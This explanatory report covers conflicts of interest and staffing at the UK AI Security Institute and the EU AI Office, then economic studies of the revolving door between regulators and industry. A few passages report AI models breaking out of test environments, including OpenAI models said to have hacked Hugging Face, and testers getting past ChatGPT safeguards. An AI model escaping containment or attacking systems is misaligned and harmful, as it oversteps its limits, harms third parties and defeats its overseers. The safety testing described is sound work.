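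The institute's record is good evidence that the hiring worked. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, then shared the results so the company could fix the weaknesses. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

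But the institute has no regulatory power and relies on companies' goodwill for access. The companies don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. The ministry that houses the institute also wants those companies' business, and the government announced a deal with Anthropic when it renamed the institute in 2025. A tester there might hesitate to embarrass a partner company even if she owned no shares in it.

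### How Ian Hogarth gave up his AI shares

Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, so the government had to address his financial conflict of interest before he could oversee tests of the company's models. The UK government's June 2023 announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built large models or safety tools for them.

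He made the agreement with DSIT's permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. The terms appear in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025):

| Interest | What he did |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI | Arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares |
| Faculty, an AI consultancy | Sold his shares, although DSIT considered it outside the institute's scope |
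| Plural, his venture capital firm | Stayed a partner, but recused himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within that scope |

He also promised to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses.

Under the most unusual term, Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than on the day of the sale. Otherwise he could have profited by delaying the sale while the taskforce's work, or the attention it brought to AI, raised the price. US officials who sell at the market price keep any such gain.

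Selling cost him a lot. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. A stake worth £100,000 at the first valuation would be worth £22.5 million at the second, before allowing for new shares that reduced early investors' portions. The size of his stake isn't public. He told The Star that he had a mortgage, so it "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

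The arrangement is open to two criticisms. The first is that DSIT was slow to make it public. DSIT first published the register on 18 October 2024, according to the update history of its *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). That was sixteen months after Hogarth started, and until then outsiders largely had to trust that the sales were happening. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its advisers' financial waivers before they meet.

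Critics can also question why he remained a partner at Plural and a director of several start-ups, including Oriole Networks, which develops networking equipment for AI data centres. DSIT decided which companies fell within the institute's scope, but a company outside that scope, such as a supplier to AI developers, could still gain or lose from policy on advanced models. In the United States, section 208 would have treated his partners' financial interests as his own, so he might well have needed a waiver, as David Sacks did.

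Hogarth still gave up more than Sacks appears to have. The register names the companies, so anyone who thinks DSIT drew the scope too narrowly can point to a specific company.

### Faculty: a contractor that works for both sides

Faculty resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises businesses and ministries on how to use them, as Jolly (2025) reported in the Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*. Faculty does not build its own models. DSIT's official notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, shows that the department bought safety research from Faculty for the taskforce in 2023.

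In November 2024 the institute hired Faculty to study how people use language models for crime and other undesirable purposes. It said Faculty would be a "significant strategic collaborator" of the team that tests safeguards, according to the copy of Jolly's article at Rainbow Radio (2025). Faculty was also working directly with OpenAI, and experts had already told Politico that this might be a conflict of interest.

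If Faculty found an easy way to make an OpenAI model help fraudsters, a blunt report would serve the institute but could hurt a product that Faculty sells. Faculty also had reason to keep ministers happy, since it held at least £26.6 million of government contracts, according to the Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that Faculty had placed an employee inside DSIT, and quoted critics who feared that the government was outsourcing AI policy.

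Faculty had answered a similar complaint before the institute existed. Its head of communications, Holly Searle, said it had "strong governance procedures in place to guard against conflicts of interest" and had won its government contracts through the proper process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining*. After Jolly's article, a Faculty executive told Sifted that many people had "treated it as an advert". His comment was about the company's military work and did not address the concern about OpenAI.

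In Faculty's favour, it has no model of its own to protect, and it knows from its consulting how organisations use these systems. The institute could have used that knowledge and still avoided most of the conflict by having its own staff run any test of an OpenAI model. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. Faculty tested OpenAI's o1 model but did not give Jolly a list of the companies whose models it had tested.

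Hogarth's sale of his Faculty shares looks sensible in this light. The institute he chaired was paying Faculty, and that alone was a good reason for him not to own part of the company, even though DSIT was right that Faculty did not build large models.

### Staffing the EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that size.

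| Date | Staff |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Target of more than 140 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with plans for 35 more by the end of the year |
| June 2026 | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |

Pisonero Hernández reported the June 2026 figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Either a few people had left or the two counts used different definitions. Both counts are far below the minimum of 200 people that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), had asked for in the safety and compliance units alone.

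Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job adverts. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with Britain somewhat. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI.

Pay is only one of the obstacles. In July 2026 the office invited applications for about 40 jobs in 2027, subject to the budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) sets these conditions:

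- Contracts last one year at first, with extensions up to six years in total.
- Applicants must be EU citizens and know a second EU language well enough to do the job.
- They must pass a multiple-choice test from the EU's recruitment office.
- Passing the test does not guarantee a job.

A safety researcher in London can't apply for the post in Brussels if she is British. Otherwise, she would have to give up a secure job for a one-year contract. The advert's only sentence on conflicts of interest states that rules will apply, without describing them. An applicant with shares in an AI developer would want to know much earlier whether she had to sell them.

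Hiring takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The informal aim of balancing 27 nationalities slows hiring further. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed out that few Europeans have the right skills, and that many who have them move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

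The office has still recruited some strong people. The first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and it later hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But at least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

Two senior technical posts were especially hard to fill. One was for a lead scientific adviser to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. Applications for that post closed in December 2024. The other post was head of the safety unit. Both were still vacant in autumn 2025, after the EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect in August.

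### Who should lead the AI Office

The Commission had no such trouble filling the top job at its AI Office, because it promoted someone it already employed. In April 2024, three MEPs from the Greens, the liberals and the centre-right asked how it would choose the director. They wanted an international expert with a proven record and a deep understanding of AI (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*). Roberto Viola, the official in charge, would not discuss the selection, according to Table.Media's *AI Office head*.

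In June the job went to Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated the Commission's AI policy, took over the regulatory unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

Appointing an insider has advantages. Sioli already knew the Commission, whose decisions have to hold up in court, and nobody needed to screen her for a recent job at an AI developer. The MEPs complained mostly about competence and openness. Choosing an official is reasonable if she has technical experts around her, which made the vacant adviser's post a more serious problem. The Commission could easily have answered the complaint about openness by publishing its criteria before it chose.

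### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act gives the office another source of expertise by requiring a panel of independent experts. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets out how the panel works. Members serve in a personal capacity for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms.

The Act requires members to have relevant expertise, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work objectively. The Commission's rules allow no more than three members from any country and give preference to the under-represented gender when candidates are equally qualified.

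Members may not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide to the law. Each one must publish a declaration of interests. According to the European Commission's call for applications (2025), the declarations cover family members, and experts must update them when their circumstances change.

The Commission opened the call in June 2025, closed it in September and announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began. The European Commission website lists at least one person from each of the 27 member states and 13 from other countries, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. The panel therefore gives the office access to people it could not employ. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, as chair.

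The independence test covers ties to companies rather than opinions, so Bengio's frequent warnings that AI could endanger humanity do not count against him. Past and indirect ties are harder to judge. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and another member, Marius Hobbhahn, founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for developers. Someone paid to test a company's model is not its employee, but may want to be hired again. The Commission publishes members' biographies and declarations together, so readers can at least look for such ties, which they can't do with the FDA's unpublished authorisations.

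The panel's main formal power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. If Halden, the imaginary developer, told the office that its new model was too weak for those rules, but panel members found that it matched models already covered by them, they could send an alert with their reasons. The Commission could then demand Halden's documents or test the model, but it would not have to.

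So far the panel has mostly helped the office ask questions. After a special meeting in October 2026 on models that had escaped their developers' control, members suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model broke out of its test environment, whether the breakout affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work but doesn't mention an alert.

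### The industrial AI envoy

The panel seems to have attracted little public opposition, but another Commission appointment that week attracted plenty. The Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, to advise it on getting industry to adopt AI faster. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that the Italian MEP Brando Benifei and 40 colleagues asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its assessment of his conflicts.

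The Commission replied that it had "robust safeguards". Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported that Snabe would suspend his roles on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027.

Someone who suspends a board seat still keeps any shares they own. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory said Snabe owned AI shares worth millions of euros, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, has opened an inquiry into his appointment. Snabe promotes AI and does not enforce the AI Act, so he doesn't decide cases about Siemens or Google, but his advice could still help them. The disclosures the Commission was using for its 60 scientists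 would have been a good model for his.

### Consultants and the code of practice

The AI Office also needed outside help with its code of practice, a voluntary document on how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three MEPs had questioned how the Commission was choosing them. The office separately hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the work.

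In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman alleging that the consultancies had conflicts of interest, according to Euronews (2025). The groups had first raised the issue in April. They said the Commission had not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

Consultancies often sell advice on adopting AI and complying with rules about it. A consultancy that helped with the code could favour wording that suited its clients, or learn early what advice to sell them. The risk depends largely on what these firms did. MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported that the thirteen experts wrote the text while the contractors managed the process. But someone who summarises hundreds of comments for the drafters can influence the result by choosing which to emphasise.

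The Commission could easily have reduced the suspicion by publishing the contractors' tasks and their clients in the AI industry. A year later, it applied stricter standards to the scientific panel, although the code probably affects companies more than most of the panel's advice will.

### Testing by agreement and by law

The two bodies differ most in what they can make companies do.

| | British institute | EU AI Office |
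| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | About 250 staff two years after it began | Two years to reach its original target of 140 |
| Expertise | More than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff of AI companies | About 40 people in the safety unit, plus 60 part-time advisers |
| Disclosure | Named the chair's main AI holdings after sixteen months | Publishes the advisers' interests, but was slow to answer questions about its envoy |
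| Legal power over developers | None | Can demand information, test models, restrict sales and impose fines |

The EU powers in the last row came into force on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them by article. The office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model and require access to it under Article 92, and order changes or withdrawal from the market under Article 93. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Halden had a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million. With a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

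The office began using these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Before August, the British institute often had better access to models than the EU did, despite having no legal power. It tested Mythos in April. In June, Virkkunen could only tell the MEP who asked about the model that access would become mandatory in August and that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies seem to have cooperated with the British institute partly because its testers found problems the companies wanted to fix. They would have less reason to cooperate if a test threatened a profitable release.

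The EU's powers should help most in that situation, but the office can only ask about problems it knows of. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The office has since used its new powers to ask OpenAI about such incidents, and its small technical staff will have to judge whether the answers are complete.

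## Leaving for industry: what the revolving door does to decisions

Most disputes over appointees concern their earlier jobs. The prospect of a future job may affect their decisions just as much, and it is much harder to screen for. Ines, the imaginary official who hopes to work for Halden, may decide how hard to test the company's model long before she has anything to disclose.

Critics speak of a revolving door because people move in both directions between regulators and the companies they oversee. Economists have mostly studied moves from regulators into industry, and their findings conflict on whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials more lenient or stricter.

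### Two predictions

Officials may go easy on companies that could hire them. If Halden would pay Ines three times her salary, and she believes it is less likely to hire officials who caused it trouble, she has a reason to call a borderline result a pass. Nobody has to offer her anything for this to happen, because she can guess what the company would like.

But companies also pay for skill, which could make officials stricter. Halden needs people who can find a model's flaws before a government tester does, and a tester who has already found one has shown that she can. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) models this argument mathematically. The skills that make a regulator attractive to industry can also make her better at her current job, and she may regulate more aggressively to show that she has them.

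Which prediction holds depends on why the company wants to hire the official. deHaan, Koh and colleagues explain in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014) that officials have a reason to build up their technical knowledge if employers want them for it, but a reason to make friends and avoid fights if employers want them for their influence inside the agency.

Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) describes another possible benefit. A power company may hesitate to build a plant if it fears that regulators will later refuse to let it recover the cost. In Salant's model, regulators who may one day work for the company can help sustain the cooperation needed for investment. This benefits customers only if the company's fear was reasonable.

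### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Most inventors apply through law firms, which often hire former examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 with later lists of licensed patent practitioners and their employers.

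The study tests whether an examiner was unusually generous to the law firm that later hired her. Some examiners are generous to everyone and some firms submit better applications, so the study adjusts for both. The office also assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group, so she couldn't pick the easy ones.

Patent examiners' grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers, or about 76 to 79 grants per 100 applications instead of 67. Later inventors cited the patents that examiners granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker inventions.

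An examiner might have joined a firm because its applications had impressed her, in which case the jobs would follow from the decisions and not the other way round. Three further results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous, by about 5 points, to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring more.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up, while examiners who stayed in government did not.

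Tabakovic and Wollmann still don't recommend a ban on such moves. Their data can't show whether the prospect of a better job also attracted good examiners or made them work harder. The examiners also may not have struck any deals, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same figures.

### Prosecutors who became tougher

The study by deHaan and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. It followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil lawsuits over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. If the lawyers who left had been currying favour, their cases should have ended more leniently than their colleagues'.

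The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the lawsuit, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. It did not consider whether the SEC won or settled, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can be harsh or lenient.

Lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages than other lawyers in cases that involved damages, and did about as well on the other two measures. The gap was clearer for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work had won 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm at the median, and were about 7% more likely to have charged the chief executive.

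Some results were weaker, however, for lawyers who worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, before joining a specialist firm, and for those who joined firms with many SEC alumni. Firms may have hired these lawyers for their contacts.

The main limitation is that the study starts after the SEC has sued. A lawyer could do a much bigger favour by dropping an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish data on the people it investigated and never charged. The study also leaves out senior officials and rulemaking.

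In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms with other SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference in their results. This is some evidence against assuming that recruits from industry will be lenient toward it, although suing companies over their accounts is very different from testing AI models.

### Credit analysts and bank regulators

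Credit analysts work for private rating agencies, but like regulators they judge companies that may later hire them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but the study found no sign that they inflated other firms' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at a modest 10% or so of a standard deviation.

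Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts who might move to the investment banks that sell the securities they rate. *The Job Rating Game* (2019), her summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of such a job made ratings 38% to 44% more accurate. She also found evidence consistent with capture. The same analyst may work harder on every rating but still bias the few that matter to a likely employer.

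*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former staff of bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if regulators were trading leniency for jobs.

Lucca and colleagues suggest that during periods of strict enforcement, regulators learn things banks will pay to know. This is only partly reassuring, because it gives regulators a reason to favour complicated rules that only they understand. The study also tracks job moves, not individual decisions, so it can't rule out favours to particular banks.

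The CVs also show that such staff have become harder to keep, and that better-educated staff left sooner. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

### Why the results differ

The effect may vary by agency, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues. The table compares the jobs in these studies.

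| Job | One person's control over a decision | Who can check it | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent examiner | Nearly complete | Supervisors, who rarely look closely | Lenient to future employers |
| SEC trial lawyer | Shared with superiors | Judges, the press and other law firms | Tougher on average |
| Credit analyst | Usually shared with a committee | Investors, who can compare agencies | Slightly lenient to future employers |
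| Bank regulator | Usually shared with a team | Mostly other officials | No sign of a trade in overall job moves |

Much of the difference between patent examiners and SEC lawyers is probably due to how much control they have over a decision. An examiner can grant a patent almost alone, and her name is on the cover sheet that the law firm receives. An SEC lawyer who wanted to settle for too little would have to persuade her superiors, and other firms could read the settlement.

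Credit analysts favored companies that later hired them, even though anyone could compare their ratings. Those companies benefited directly from the analysts' decisions. By contrast, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when a prosecutor is tough, and may even gain clients.

The incentive to be lenient also depends on the number of possible employers. Suppose an industry job would pay Ines $300,000 a year more than her current one. Going easy on Halden raises her chance of a job there by 10 percentage points, which is worth $30,000 a year on average. If she exposes a flaw in Halden's model instead, her chance of a job at each other developer rises by 4 points. That adds up to 40 points, or $120,000 a year, if there are ten other developers, but only 8 points, or $24,000, if there are two, which is less than she would gain by going easy on Halden.

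### What section 207 forbids

US law does little to stop officials from taking industry jobs. Section 207 of title 18, another criminal statute, mainly limits whom they can contact afterwards on an employer's behalf:

- A former official may never try to influence the government on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if she worked on it personally and substantially. Covington's *Don’t Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes this as a ban on "switching sides".
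- For two years, the same applies to such matters if they were pending under her responsibility in her last year, even if she did no work on them.
- For one year, a senior official may not contact her former agency to seek official action on any matter.

Violations can bring fines and up to five years in prison. But whether an official counts as "senior" depends partly on pay, and the threshold is 86.5% of a salary level for top officials, or about $197,000 at 2026 rates. Extra pay for working in an expensive city doesn't count, so every engineer on the General Schedule falls below the threshold, though some of the FDA's better-paid scientists could cross it.

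Suppose Ines tests Halden's model as a GS-15 engineer at the US AI institute and then joins Halden. She can never argue with the government about that test on Halden's behalf. But she can privately advise her new colleagues on how to argue, because the bans on behind-the-scenes help cover only certain former officials. On her first day at Halden, she can probably contact the institute about the company's next model. She can also lobby against a general testing standard she helped write, since it doesn't involve specific parties.

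The law exempts communications that only provide scientific or technical information, if the agency has approved the procedure. The exemption is useful because an AI agency needs to hear from developers' engineers, but explaining a test result is hard to distinguish from arguing about it.

Officials have stricter duties before they leave. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a legal textbook, lists recusal during job negotiations among the main federal limits. Section 208 requires recusal once negotiations begin, and the ethics regulations can require it earlier. If Ines sends her CV to Halden while she is testing its model, she has to stop testing it. Officials who file public financial reports must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate.

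These duties would not have covered much of the leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, because an official can hope for a job for years without applying for one. The examiners they studied were lenient to firms they might have liked to join, including many that never hired them.

Presidents have often added their own restrictions by making appointees sign ethics pledges. Campaign Legal Center's *Stopping the Revolving Door* reports that the second Trump administration, unlike its predecessors, has not limited lobbyists this way. By 2 April 2026 the group had counted at least 47 former lobbyists among the administration's senior appointees and nominees. More than 15 of them would probably have faced a ban or limits under the three previous administrations' pledges.

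### What longer bans do to recruitment

Some officials give up pay to avoid even a one-year ban on contacting their old agency. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just below the threshold that triggers the ban. In the 35 agencies where the bunching was clearest, about 31% of regulators gave up roughly $11,000 in pay to stay under the threshold, for instance by forgoing promotions.

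SEC staff were exempt from the threshold until 2013, and their salaries bunched below it only after the exemption ended. A quirk of the pay scales is therefore unlikely to explain the bunching.

The agencies with bunching also issued fewer rules, and those rules were cheaper to comply with. Kalmenovitz and colleagues see this as a sign of capture, but it is weaker evidence than the bunching itself, because these agencies differ from others in many ways and a rule that is cheap to comply with isn't necessarily lenient. The estimates also vary between versions of the paper. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that these regulators sacrificed 15% of their potential pay in one version and 5% in another.

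The paper also simulates changes to the ban. Removing it would raise recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Doubling its length would reduce the distortion by 2.7% and modestly reduce the number of people willing to work for the government. If these estimates are roughly right, a somewhat longer ban on contacts would deter few recruits. However, the simulation covers the whole federal workforce, and most federal employees don't have offers from companies like OpenAI, so the results may not hold for AI experts.

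Evidence from the states is less encouraging. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared electricity prices between 1960 and 1996 in states that began restricting officials' later jobs at different times. If the laws had stopped utility regulators from favouring power companies, prices should have fallen. Industrial prices grew more slowly for about three years, but prices for homes and shops didn't change.

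The laws may also have affected who served as commissioner. Commissioners in states with such laws served shorter terms and were less likely to move to the private sector, and Law and Long (2011) found that they had less expertise. Those states may have differed in other ways too, but this finding should still worry any agency already short of engineers.

Other restrictions seem to have improved decisions. Brancaccio and Kang (2025) studied officials who issue bonds for towns and cities. After states limited the jobs these officials could take afterward, the bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence (described in Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026, *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*).

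Fisman and colleagues studied revolving-door laws for state legislators. Before the laws, 6.1% of departing legislators registered as lobbyists within a year, and the laws cut that by 3.9 percentage points. But they also reduced the number of new candidates by about 15%, from an average of 0.92. The fall was steepest among independents and moderates, probably because people with strong convictions will run regardless of their career prospects after office. The results on candidates' education were mixed.

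Legislators have to win elections, so the parallel with regulators is loose. But the same thing could happen at an AI agency. A long ban would deter engineers who might like to return to industry more than it would campaigners, so the agency might end up with fewer financial conflicts of interest and more objections about bias.

Gamalerio and Trombetta (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Jumping Without Parachutes*, a study of Italian local politics. Restrictions there mostly deterred less educated politicians, for whom a politically connected job was often the best one available. AI engineers are in the opposite position because companies want them for their skills, so the best of them would lose the most from a ban on working for developers.

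### Officials who left for drug and AI companies

Moves from the FDA to industry are common. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the BMJ on 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the agency between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. The study didn't examine whether those reviewers had been lenient toward their future employers.

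Senior officials make the same move too. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, left in January 2025 and became Pfizer's chief medical officer the next month. Peter Marks, the head of its vaccine centre, joined Eli Lilly later that year, after the new administration forced him out. A long ban on industry jobs would be especially harsh on people like Marks, who didn't choose to leave.

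Elizabeth Kelly made the best-known move from government to industry in AI. As the first director of the US AI institute, she oversaw its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She left in February 2025 and is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to her Concordia profile, *Elizabeth Kelly*.

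There is no public evidence that she favoured Anthropic. The institute announced its agreements with the two companies on the same day, and she left during a change of administration that put her job and the institute's future in doubt. Section 207 probably bars her for life from lobbying the government about the Anthropic agreement, but not from working for the company. Even so, anyone negotiating with a developer on the institute's behalf now knows that the developer might later hire them.

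Developers have since hired more people from the Trump administration. At least two former Trump officials joined Anthropic in 2026 and at least three joined OpenAI, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战*, a Chinese news report from October (Zhao, 2026).

| Person | Government job | Company job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, from February 2026 |
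| Sihao Huang | Led the AI team at the White House science office | Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy, from September 2026 |
| Thomas Lind | Worked on AI policy for the national cyber director | OpenAI's national security policy team, by early October 2026 |

Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in the report that developers know the administration can affect their business in many ways, from government purchasing to export controls. She thought they had learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. She also offered a less cynical reason for the moves, saying that officials who want to shape how society governs AI often have more influence inside a developer.

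*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for the Revolving Door Project, argues that companies hire former officials to get weak rules and lucrative contracts. The claim about contracts has some support. A 2025 study by Emery and Faccio, cited by Fisman and colleagues, found that firms employing former regulators were more likely to win government contracts. But companies that want government work have other reasons to hire people who understand it.

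Not every AI official leaves for a developer. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. But most chief AI officers manage their own agency's use of AI, so developers have less to gain from pleasing them than from pleasing regulators.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

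A tester's job at the US AI institute appears closer to a patent examiner's than to an SEC lawyer's. Testers have considerable freedom to decide which attacks to try and when to stop. ABC News reported that the institute has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't compare one tester's results with anyone else's. The few companies whose models testers examine are also among their most likely future employers.

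But she has less to offer a future employer than a patent examiner does. A patent is valuable in itself, but a friendly report from the institute doesn't license anything. A hostile one, though, could now lead the Commerce Department to act. She also needs favours less. The patent office recruits most of its examiners straight from university, and a few years there is their main qualification for a better-paid job, whereas an engineer who has already worked at Anthropic can probably go back whatever she writes.

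Developers also have good reason to hire testers who can break their safeguards. Staff at the British institute could earn far more in industry, and their record of finding serious gaps in the leading models is consistent with that incentive.

The risk is probably greater for officials who work on policy. A company that hires someone from the White House may want her understanding of government, her contacts or both. It is also harder to tell whether she did the company a favour, because failing to propose a rule leaves less evidence than cutting a test short.

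Because there are so few developers, Ines could also help Halden by being unusually harsh on its main rival. Studies like the one of SEC lawyers would miss this favoritism and count it as tough enforcement.

Statistical studies are unlikely to settle the question soon. By a common rule of thumb, a study would need about 320 tests of models from companies that later hired the tester, and as many of other companies' models, to reliably detect a rise in the pass rate from 67% to 77%. A small institute that tests a few dozen models a year would need decades to do that many tests, whereas the patent office handles that many applications in a few hours.
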